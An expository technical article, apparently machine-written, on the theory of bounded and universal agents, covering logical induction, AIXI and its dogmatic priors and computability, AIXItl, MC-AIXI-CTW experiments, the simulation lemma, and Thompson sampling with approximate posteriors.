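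The logician Haim Gaifman proposed that an agent that confirms more and more cases of a general claim, and will eventually confirm them all, should approach certainty in the claim. No computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, a logical inductor for arithmetic learns to be nearly certain at step $n$ that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction shorter than $f(n)$ symbols. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the probability the inductor gives to the general claim that no contradiction exists stays below 1 even in the limit.

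### What the guarantees cost

The construction is far too slow to be practical. If the firm trades in 50 sentences and the computer tries prices in steps of one cent, there are more than $10^{100}$ possible price lists, and testing one list can require checking up to $2^{50}$ worlds. The number of sentences also grows as more traders join.

The waiting times are just as bad. The firm gains less than one dollar and the other copies lose at most two dollars. The copy of trader number $k$ with a budget of one dollar can therefore gain up to $3 \times 2^{k+1}$ dollars before the construction has to stop it. If the trader who profits from price swings is number 100 on the list, this limit is about $7.6 \times 10^{30}$ dollars. At 20 cents per swing, the proof allows the price of the twin prime conjecture to swing almost $4 \times 10^{31}$ times, and it sets no limit on how many days pass between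 swings.

A better construction might improve these numbers, but for any logical inductor for arithmetic, no program can compute when each theorem's price will settle close to 1. Suppose a program could compute a deadline for each sentence and each level below 1, such as 0.99 or 0.999, after which the sentence's price stays above that level if the sentence is a theorem. Anyone could then find out whether a sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a day after some deadline when the price is not above that deadline's level. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so the second succeeds. The two searches would therefore decide provability in arithmetic, which no program can do.

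The criterion also doesn't restrict prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. An agent could set every price to 50 cents for the first million days and still meet the criterion. The theorems apply only to its eventual beliefs, so its early beliefs might be good or bad.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticizes the theory for related reasons. The theory provides no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can achieve and no effective estimate of how much computation a given task requires. An agent also cannot direct a logical inductor towards a question that matters for a decision, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. The inventors of logical induction concede this, and compare their algorithm to Solomonoff's theory rather than to practical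 methods of inference. Researchers disagree about whether ideals of this kind lead to practical algorithms. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents the theory as one answer to what an agent should believe when its search for a proof runs out of time, a problem that arises for agents that cooperate only after proving something about each other.

### From belief to choice

An agent might choose actions by taking probabilities from a logical inductor and maximizing expected utility. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) explains that this fails because the agent has to judge options it doesn't take. If it never takes an option, the probability of taking it goes to zero, and the logical induction criterion no longer ensures reasonable beliefs about what would happen if it did. A mistaken belief that the option is terrible could therefore last forever,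 because the agent would never test it.

Their example shows that even unlimited knowledge would not solve the problem. A program chooses between a sure payment of 1/2 and a gamble that pays 1 if the program, when run on this very problem, chooses the sure payment, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent knows what it will choose. If it knows it will take the sure payment, the gamble is worth 1, so it should gamble. If it knows it will gamble, the gamble is worth 0, so it should take the sure payment. Either way it contradicts itself, so no such agent can exist.

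A deterministic agent can't achieve low regret in this problem either. Whichever option it takes, the other would have given 1/2 more reward, so its regret grows by 1/2 every round. Random choices that the environment can't predict would avoid this, but Oesterheld and his co-authors don't think rationality should require an agent to randomize. They replace regret with a standard that uses only the rewards the agent actually receives.

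The agent faces a series of decisions. In round $t$ it chooses an option, states an estimate $e_t$ of its reward, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward $h_t$. A bounded rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. The average of $e_t-r_t$ over all rounds so far must tend to zero or below.
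- It covers every hypothesis in a given class. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of $r_t-h_t$ over the tests, must then fall without limit across the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Neither condition is useful alone. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0. It can also avoid ever having to test a hypothesis by always estimating 1, because no hypothesis can give a higher estimate.

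Together, the two conditions lead to sensible bets on π. Suppose one option pays a distant binary digit of π, which the agent cannot predict, and the other pays a known amount that alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. One hypothesis recommends the known amount and promises exactly that amount. It always keeps its promise, so its record stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least as high as the known amount. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.499. On average it earns slightly more than it promises, so the estimates must eventually be at least 0.499 too. The same holds for promises even closer to 0.5.

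The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 when the known amount is 0.3 and at least 0.7 when it is 0.7, so their average must approach at least 0.6. Because the agent may not overestimate, its average earnings must do the same. Always taking the digit or always taking the known amount earns an average of only 0.5. The agent can reach 0.6 only by taking the digit when the known amount is 0.3 and taking the known amount when it is 0.7, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

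### An auction among hypotheses

To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis therefore loses money only when it promises too much, and if it keeps doing so, it eventually can no longer win.

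Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so that a bad start does not exclude it forever. In the paper's example, hypothesis number $i$ gets $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but its allowance per round shrinks to zero. Balances never become negative, so the agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance across all hypotheses, which is about 24 after a million rounds. This limits the agent's average overestimation to about 0.000024 per round, so the bound is useful after a finite number of rounds.

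Coverage has no comparable bound. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends an option that always gives a reward of 0.4, the tenth recommends one that always gives 0.5, and each promises exactly the reward its option gives. The tenth hypothesis has to accumulate more than 0.4 before it can outbid the first, and its allowance in round $n$ is $1/(100n)$. If no other hypothesis recommends the better option, the agent will take the worse one for more than $10^{17}$ rounds. A different allowance could shorten this delay, but the criterion doesn't require the agent to learn by any particular time.

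The auction needs far less computation than a logical inductor. If every hypothesis runs in time of order $g(t)$, the agent needs time $g(t)$ multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Time of order $g(t)$ is not enough, for much the same reason that no computable predictor can dominate all computable predictors. If the agent ran within the hypotheses' time limit, one hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it would never gather the evidence it needs to reject the hypothesis.

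If an efficient program can identify, in each round, an option with a guaranteed minimum reward, such an agent's average reward will in the limit be at least the average of those minimums. In the problem with the self-referential gamble, it learns to take the sure 1/2 in almost every round. If an option's rewards look random to any program with the agent's computing power, the agent's average reward will in the limit be at least their mean. The guarantees are weaker when two such agents play against each other. They can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could secure alone, including cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would do better by defecting whatever the other does.

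Oesterheld and his co-authors leave open whether a stronger criterion could also make the agent's estimates coherent, as a logical inductor's prices are in the limit. Their agent is also designed to learn which option gives the highest reward in the current round, ignoring how its choice affects later rounds. If one option gives a reward of 0.5 now and nothing afterwards, and another gives 0.4 now and leads to a reward of 1 in the next round, the agent learns to take the first option.

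## Acting: computable versions of AIXI and what they still guarantee

An agent whose actions have lasting consequences has to plan, and AIXI plans to the end of its lifetime. No other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. A computable approximation can hardly have stronger guarantees than AIXI, and AIXI's guarantees are very weak with some priors.

### Bad priors

Switching a predictor to a different universal machine changes its total loss by at most a constant. The predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so the data correct a bad prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no such guarantee. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a false belief about an action it avoids can last forever.

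Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers in every cycle. The left one pays 0.1 and the right one pays 1, but the agent suspects that pulling the right lever even once would reduce all later rewards to 0. Leike and Hutter turn this kind of suspicion into a universal prior. They start from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$, such as always pulling the left lever. They then define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 for ever from the first time the agent does anything else. The new mixture is

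$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. It still gives some weight to every semicomputable environment, so it is as universal as the original. Leike and Hutter call it a dogmatic prior, because fear of punishment makes AIXI conform to whatever policy the designer picked.

While the agent follows $\pi$, the environments $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees, so their weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If we scale rewards so that the value of any future lies between 0 and 1, deviating from $\pi$ has value 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$. Its expected value is therefore at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.048 for $\varepsilon=0.05$. Once the agent has learned how much reward the left lever gives, it expects about 0.1 from staying with that lever, so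 it never tries the right one.

The theorem says that for every computable policy, there is a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI copy the policy whenever the policy's expected future reward under $\xi$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. AIXI may deviate only when the expected reward is so low that it has little to lose. In a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct guess, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets every third symbol right, although guessing by coin toss would get half of them right. AIXI does succeed at this task if it looks only one step ahead, because it then ignores any later punishment for deviating.

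Leike and Hutter consider the machines behind such priors unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. One natural rule would require that the machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short interpreters, but a dogmatic machine can satisfy it. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, the dogmatic machine can imitate the standard one with only five extra bits. The interpreter that lets the standard machine imitate the dogmatic one mainly has to describe the standard machine and the policy, and a policy like "always pull the left lever" has a very short description. The rule also leaves open which machine should be the standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by looking for a stable distribution over machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

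Leaving the mixture out of the hypothesis class doesn't help either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to such classes by pairing each environment with a much more heavily weighted copy that punishes deviations.

These results undermine two arguments that AIXI is optimal. The first uses a measure of intelligence, due to Shane Legg and Hutter, that averages an agent's expected reward over all environments with universal weights. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same machine. With a dogmatic prior, however, its score on a measure that uses a different machine can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Similarly, for any chosen margin, there is a measure on which an agent that does nothing scores within that margin of the maximum. The second argument is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy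 does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. However, every policy is Pareto optimal, because whenever two policies differ, some computable environment rewards the first forever from the point where their actions first differ and gives the second nothing.

AIXI keeps one guarantee under any universal prior: it learns to predict the value of its own behavior. The agent at the levers is right that the left lever gives a reward of 0.1, but it is wrong about the right lever. The usual remedy is to make it explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, about one draw in 21 would come from the part of the mixture without the added punishment, which gives the agent a chance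 to try the right lever.

Another remedy, Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, has a guarantee that holds for every universal machine. In every environment in the class, the time-averaged gap between the value it achieves and the best value available from its current position goes to zero. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, because BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by walking into a trap. Once it is inside, even the best policy earns almost nothing, so the gap is close to zero. No agent can guarantee that the gap itself, and not just its average, goes to zero in all computable environments.

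### How far from computable AIXI is

Even if we accept some prior as reasonable, a computer still has to find AIXI's actions. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows with a short argument that no program can do so, whichever universal machine AIXI uses.

Suppose a program computed AIXI's actions. Then a computable environment could run this program alongside the agent, giving a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions match the program's output and a reward of 1 forever after the first mismatch. Since AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, its expected reward in this environment falls towards zero while it matches the program. But the environment has some positive weight $w$ in AIXI's mixture and fits every observation perfectly, so AIXI always expects at least $w$ from deviating. Once its expected reward from matching the program falls below $w$, AIXI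 must deviate, which contradicts the assumption.

The same construction defeats any computable agent that doesn't randomize. The agent never earns any reward in the environment built for it, although a single different action would have brought a reward of 1 in every later cycle.

Solomonoff's predictions are also incomputable, but a program can converge to them. Even convergence can be impossible for AIXI as Hutter originally defined it for an infinite future.

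The simpler problem is that two actions may have exactly the same value. The agent can take either, but the computation has to settle on one. If the estimates for both actions keep moving towards the same number, their order may keep changing, and the provisional choice may change with it. A fixed rule for ties, such as preferring the left lever, doesn't solve this, because recognizing that two values are equal is harder than finding the larger one when they differ.

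An epsilon-optimal agent avoids this problem because it only has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value. It can keep its current choice unless another action looks better by a clear margin, so it eventually stops switching as the estimates converge. The agent loses little value, because $\varepsilon$ can shrink over time at any computable rate, and the agent's value then converges to the optimum.

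The other obstacle comes from how AIXI counts rewards. Some programs in its mixture stop producing output, so an environment may end. Let $P(e_{t:m})$ be the probability that the environment lasts from cycle $t$ to cycle $m$ and produces the observations and rewards $e_t,\ldots,e_m$, given the history and the agent's policy. Let $\gamma_k$ be the weight that the agent gives to a reward in cycle $k$, and $\Gamma_t$ the sum of all weights from cycle $t$ on. The original definition of a policy's value is

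$$V=\frac1{\Gamma_t}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{t:m}}(\gamma_t r_t+\cdots+\gamma_m r_m)\,P(e_{t:m})$$

As $m$ grows, every history that ends drops out of the sum, along with its rewards, so the agent counts only the rewards it receives in worlds that last for ever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends, and another gives 0.01, after which the world continues for ever without further rewards. The original AIXI takes the second action, although its reward is a hundred times smaller. Leaving out the worlds that end makes the value harder to compute, just as removing the programs that stop printing made the Solomonoff prior harder to compute.

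Leike and Hutter replace this with a recursive definition, which counts each reward when it arrives:

$$W=\frac1{\Gamma_t}\sum_{m=t}^{\infty}\sum_{e_{t:m}}\gamma_m r_m\,P(e_{t:m})$$

Rewards are never negative here, so looking further ahead can't reduce the total. A computer can therefore approximate the necessary sums from below, which makes the optimal value limit-computable. The recursive agent also takes the action that gives a reward of 1, so its definition is arguably better as well as easier to compute.

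The table gives Leike and Hutter's results as levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, a scale of how incomputable a problem is. Level 1 means computable and level 2 means limit-computable. At level 3 a program can converge to the answer only with a halting oracle, and at level 4 it needs a stronger one.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Epsilon-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with an infinite future, original value | 4 | 3 |
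| AIXI with an infinite future, recursive value | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| an agent that knows its environment, which never ends | 2 | 1 |

These levels are upper limits. Leike and Hutter prove that, for some universal machines, even the $\varepsilon$-optimal version of the original AIXI with an infinite future is not limit-computable. They prove only that the exactly optimal recursive AIXI is incomputable, so it might still be limit-computable. The last row shows that planning is not the main obstacle. If an agent knows its environment and the environment never ends, a program can compute a policy within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best, because discounting makes rewards in the distant future negligible.

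A computer can therefore approach an epsilon-optimal recursive AIXI, and Leike and Hutter consider their search for a limit-computable perfect agent successful. But as with Solomonoff's predictions, a program that has to stop and answer is only a computable approximation, so there is still an environment in which it never receives any reward.

### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl starts from fixed limits on computation. Hutter rejects the obvious design, which keeps AIXI's planning and restricts its mixture to environments that short, fast programs can compute. That design would guarantee superiority only over agents that plan by brute force. This is a weak guarantee because such agents can perform badly. In chess, for example, a brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time is very poor.

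AIXItl instead chooses among complete agents. In each cycle $k$, a candidate program $p$ outputs an action and a number $w_k^p$, which is its claim about how much reward it will earn from then on. The program is valid if it never overrates itself, meaning that after every possible history

$$w_k^p\le V_k^{p\xi}$$

where $V_k^{p\xi}$ is the expected future reward of $p$ under AIXI's own mixture (again without the normalizing sum). Nobody can compute the right-hand side, but a computer can approach it from below. A program can therefore add up part of the sum, claim that much, and be provably valid. With enough time, provable claims can come arbitrarily close to the value of the best possible policy.

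The algorithm has a long preparation followed by a simple loop:

1. Write out every string of length $l_P$ and check whether it is a proof, in some fixed logical system, that a particular program is valid. Keep the programs for which it finds a proof.
2. Discard all programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. Modify the others so that any program that hasn't answered within $t$ steps in a cycle claims 0.
4. In each cycle, run all remaining programs on the history so far and take the action of the program with the highest claim.
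5. Receive the next observation and reward, and go back to step 4.

If two valid programs output expected-reward estimates of 40 and 55, AIXItl takes the action of the program with the estimate of 55. A third program with an estimate of 70 has no influence unless a proof of at most the permitted length shows that its estimates are never too high. Without this condition, AIXItl would follow whichever program overestimated most.

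The preparation takes time of order $l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}$, in addition to the time of order $t\cdot2^l$ per cycle. It is usually by far the larger of the two, because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program. With $l=100$ and proofs of only 200 bits, the preparation takes about $6\times10^{64}$ steps. Hutter accepts that this limits the practical significance of the bound. He also refers to a construction of his that avoids the factor $2^l$ but adds an even larger fixed computation time.

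Hutter proves that after every history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any program that has at most $l$ bits, takes at most $t$ steps per cycle, and has a validity proof of at most $l_P$ bits. The proof requirement excludes some good agents. A program might choose excellent actions quickly but need far too long to justify a high claim for them, or it might be valid but not provably so.

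The theorem also compares claims rather than rewards. Suppose a program with excellent prospects claims 50 in one cycle but only 0 in the next, because it ran out of time to justify a higher claim. Control then passes to another program that claims 10, and the first program's plan may never be completed. Hutter acknowledges a similar difficulty in chess, where one player often can't continue another's strategy mid-game. He thinks the problem is probably harmless when an agent's life consists of loosely connected episodes, since one program can then take over from another between episodes.

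Decrypting a message encrypted with RSA shows how much computation the guarantee can require, even for a task that needs little data. An agent that knows the public key has to find two prime factors of a large number. A short but extremely slow program can do this, so AIXI would need very little experience to learn it. AIXItl could in theory find the factors during its preparation, but Hutter says no practical preparation time would be enough. He expects, but does not prove, that AIXItl's behavior approaches AIXI's "in some sense" as all three limits grow.

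### MC-AIXI-CTW

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) gave up universality to build an agent that runs on an ordinary workstation. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, combines context tree weighting with a sampling search.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* adapts context tree weighting to an agent in two ways. The trees use the agent's actions as context but don't predict them. Each bit of the next observation and reward also has its own mixture of trees, which can use the bits already predicted in the same cycle. In the largest test, a version of Pac-Man, an action takes 2 bits, an observation 16 and a reward 8. The contexts there were about 96 bits long, which covers fewer than four cycles, so the agent can't learn a regularity that depends on something it saw ten moves ago.

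Exact planning is out of reach even with such a model. With four actions and $2^{16}$ possible observations, looking four cycles ahead involves more than $10^{21}$ futures. MC-AIXI-CTW uses a search method called ρUCT, which simulated only 500 of them per move in the Pac-Man test. The search builds a tree of possible histories and repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the present, follow the tree by choosing actions with the formula below and drawing observations and rewards from the model, until the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree.
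2. Add that history to the tree.
3. Continue with random actions until the planning horizon, the number of cycles the search looks ahead.
4. Add up the rewards and use the total to update the average for every history along the way.

After a history $h$, the search picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward of past simulations that took $a$, $m$ is the number of cycles left to plan, and all rewards lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. $T(h)$ counts the simulations that reached $h$, $T(ha)$ counts those that then took $a$, and $C$ sets how much the search favors rarely tried actions. Suppose one action has a scaled average of 0.6 after 90 tries and another has 0.5 after 10. With $C=1$ their scores are about 0.83 and 1.18, so the next simulation tries the second action.

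With a suitable $C$, the search's estimates converge to the values that exhaustive planning would give as the number of simulations grows, and the probability of picking a worse action goes to zero. This result takes the model as given, but a second theorem covers the model. If suitable context trees can describe the true environment, the squared error in the estimated value of any policy, summed over $b$ cycles, grows only in proportion to $\log b$.

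This guarantee holds at finite times, but it can take many cycles to become informative. Suppose the environment follows the three-context tree from the earlier example and returns only a one-bit reward each cycle. With a planning horizon of four cycles, values can differ by at most 4, and the bound on the average squared error is about 2.6 after 1,000 cycles and about 0.0045 after a million.

Neither theorem implies that the agent will act well, because it could still avoid the actions it knows least about. A third theorem addresses this for environments that meet three conditions. The next observation and reward must depend only on the current action and a fixed number of past cycles, this dependence must not change over time, and some policy must keep returning the agent to every possible situation. If the agent's mixture contains a countable set of such environments, and the agent plans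 exactly to the end of its life, its average reward approaches the best possible average as its lifespan grows. The third condition means the agent can recover from any mistake, so the threat of permanent punishment behind the dogmatic prior can't arise in these environments.

The agent that Veness and colleagues ran does not satisfy the assumptions of this theorem. Its trees allow a continuous range of probabilities, so its class is not countable, and they say that the argument for their agent "isn't completely rigorous". They suggest that a fine grid of probabilities would behave much the same, which is plausible. A more important difference is that the agent planned only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, depending on the task, rather than to the end of its life. Over such a short horizon, an agent rarely recovers the reward it gives up to gather information, so they had to make theirs take random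 actions during training, whereas AIXI can explore without a separate rule.

### What the agent learned in 2010

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems. After it had learned a model, they measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles without random exploration. To see how much the tree search contributed, they also ran a simpler planner with the same learned model and the same number of simulations. This planner compared only the possible next actions and chose all later ones at random.

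| Problem | MC-AIXI-CTW | Simpler planner | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-dimensional maze | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5,000 | 250 |
| cheese maze | 1.28 | 1.25 | 2,500 | 500 |
| tiger | 1.12 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| extended tiger | 3.97 | −0.97 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 0.24 | 25,000 | 500 |
| noughts and crosses | 0.60 | 0.59 | 500,000 | 2,500 |
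| biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 0.20 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 250 |

With these amounts of experience and search, the agent performed optimally or nearly so on all eight. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeated rock after winning with it and otherwise played at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until it loses to rock, which happens a third of the time, and then play paper to beat the repeated rock. This earns an average of exactly 0.25 per round, which the agent achieved.

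The tree search made a large difference only in the extended tiger problem. The agent sits in front of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Listening reveals the tiger's position with 85% accuracy, but only while the agent is sitting, and it has to stand up before it can open a door. The simpler planner failed to find the right sequence of actions. On most of the other problems, learning an accurate model mattered more than planning.

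MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two earlier learning agents, Active-LZ and U-Tree, on every problem where they could be compared. Active-LZ provably becomes optimal in the long run whenever a fixed number of past cycles determines what happens next, while U-Tree has no performance guarantee. Yet Active-LZ learned much more slowly than U-Tree, so an asymptotic guarantee is evidently little help in predicting how an agent does after 50,000 cycles.

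The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states, in which the agent could see only in straight lines and smell nearby food. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Its score improved with more experience and more search, but nobody knows the best possible score, so we can't tell how close the agent came to it. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect this design to cope with real images or sound, because context trees would need far too much experience to predict them.

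### Learning in place of planning

Later work changed the ideal itself so that it would look more like agents that learn their behavior. Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). It keeps AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments but adds a mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions from its past ones. After a history $h$ it chooses

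$$a=\arg\max_{a}Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected reward of taking action $a$ now and afterwards behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's formula contains a maximum for every future cycle, while this one contains only one.

For example, suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.1 or go through a door to a room with two buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other nothing. If it predicts that it would press the rewarding button half the time, it values the door at 0.5, so it goes through. Inside the room, maximizing over its next action alone is enough to find the rewarding button. After a few visits it predicts that it will press that button, and its estimate for the door rises towards 1, the value AIXI would have calculated from the start.

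If the agent had initially given itself only a 5% chance of pressing the right button, it would have taken the 0.1 every time and never corrected this prediction. Convergence therefore depends on assumptions about how well the agent predicts its own actions in situations it avoids. Catt and colleagues prove that, under such assumptions, Self-AIXI's value converges to that of AIXI with the same prior over environments, so a dogmatic prior is as harmful as before. Self-AIXI is also no easier to run, because both of its mixtures are ideal.

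*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also removes the model of the environment. Its agent applies universal induction directly to the total reward that follows an action, without predicting the observations in between. The agent is guaranteed to eventually come within a chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value, provided that its hypothesis class contains the truth about those totals. This condition is more delicate than the corresponding one for AIXI because the totals depend on the agent's later actions, so the class has to allow for the agent's own behavior.

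## How errors in belief turn into losses in action

An agent such as MC-AIXI-CTW plans with a learned model that is never exactly right. If a small error in the model reduced reward only slightly, a designer could keep most of an ideal agent's guarantee by making the error small enough. This works for an agent that plans with a fixed model, although the error may have to be tiny. It can fail for an agent whose actions determine what it learns, or whose hypothesis class doesn't include the true environment.

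### Small errors over a long future

The standard result for a fixed model is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times its size, so no policy can have a value above $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $V$ be a policy's value in the real world and $\hat V$ its value in the model. In the form that Lobel and Parr (2024) give in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*,

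$$|V-\hat V|\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the expected reward of a single step, and $\epsilon_T$ is the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute differences between the model's probability and the true one.

With $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible value is 100. If the rewards are right and $\epsilon_T$ is 0.01, the bound on the error in value is 49.5. The bound on lost reward is twice as large, because the agent may undervalue the best policy by 49.5 and overvalue the one it picks by the same amount. The agent could therefore lose up to 99 out of 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. An error of 0.01 in the rewards alone would change the value by at most 1; the difference comes from the square in the second term. With $\gamma=0.9$, the same $\epsilon_T$ limits the loss to 0.9 out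 of 10.

Lobel and Parr show that the lemma is too pessimistic. Its usual proof adds another 0.005 of misplaced probability at every step, so after 200 steps it has misplaced all the probability there is, and it keeps adding. In fact, only probability that is still in the right place can go wrong. At least $0.995^t$ of it is still right after $t$ steps, which is 37% after 200 steps. This gives the bound

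$$|V-\hat V|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

In the example, the error in value is now at most about 33 and the loss at most about 66. Lobel and Parr prove that no better bound on the error in value is possible.

A choice between two machines shows that the loss can be large. Each machine gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks. The first never breaks, and the second breaks with probability 0.01 per step. The agent's model gives both a probability of 0.005, so $\epsilon_T$ is 0.01 for each. Their true values are 100 and about 50, but the model values both at about 67. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer the better machine, and if it picks the other one, it loses about half of the possible reward.

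*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from training models differently, because better proofs can't help. One option is to train a model to predict reward directly instead of simulating each step. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers an agent that simulates $H$ steps and then receives a single reward between 0 and 1. Its error in value is at most $H$ times the error of one step, plus any error in judging the final state. A model that predicts the final reward directly avoids the factor $H$, but its prediction still has to be accurate. In both cases, the agent picks the best option whenever that option's value exceeds every other option's by more than twice the error in value. For example, if ten steps with an error of 0.005 each add up to 0.05, the agent picks the best option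 when the gap is above 0.1, and loses at most 0.1 when the gap is smaller.

### Thompson sampling

The simulation lemma takes the model's errors as given, but an agent that learns while it acts influences which of its errors it will correct. The simplest setting for studying this is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each arm gives random rewards with a fixed but unknown mean.

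Thompson sampling, one of the remedies for AIXI's failure to explore, dates from William Thompson's 1933 work on the bandit problem. In each round, the agent draws one set of mean rewards from its posterior, pulls the arm that would be best if the draw were true, and updates the posterior with the reward.

In Thompson sampling, an agent that thinks there is a 30% chance that an arm is the best pulls that arm with a probability of 30%. It therefore keeps trying arms that might be good and gradually abandons the others. Regret is the expected reward the agent loses by not always pulling the best arm. Under standard assumptions, regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt T$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. In many fixed problems, regret grows only like $\log T$, the slowest growth possible without prior knowledge. If regret is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion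 to $T$, the average loss per round does not shrink towards zero.

The guarantee for Thompson sampling relies on drawing the arms' means from the exact posterior. Given the data, the true means and the drawn means then have the same distribution, so the drawn mean of the arm the agent pulls equals, on average, the true mean of the best arm. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) points out that a proof therefore only needs to bound the error at the chosen arm. With an approximate posterior, it must also bound the error at the best arm, which the agent may rarely pull.

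### A small error that never stops costing reward

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, proved that a small constant error in the posterior can make regret linear. They measure the error with a family of divergences that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\int p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of $P$ and $Q$. Let $P$ be the posterior and $Q$ the approximation. $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ are different quantities, and each allows a different kind of failure.

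Suppose two arms have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. In every round, the approximation $Q$ divides the posterior probability that the first arm is better by 1.01 and assigns the rest to the second. Its divergence from the posterior $P$, $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$, is then at most $\ln 1.01$, just under 0.01. But the agent pulls the worse arm with a probability of at least $1-1/1.01$, or about 1%, in every round, and loses about 990 units of reward in a million rounds. An agent that sampled from the exact posterior would pull that arm less and less often. The divergence stays small because $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ is an average weighted by posterior probability, so putting extra weight on something with very low posterior probability barely changes it.

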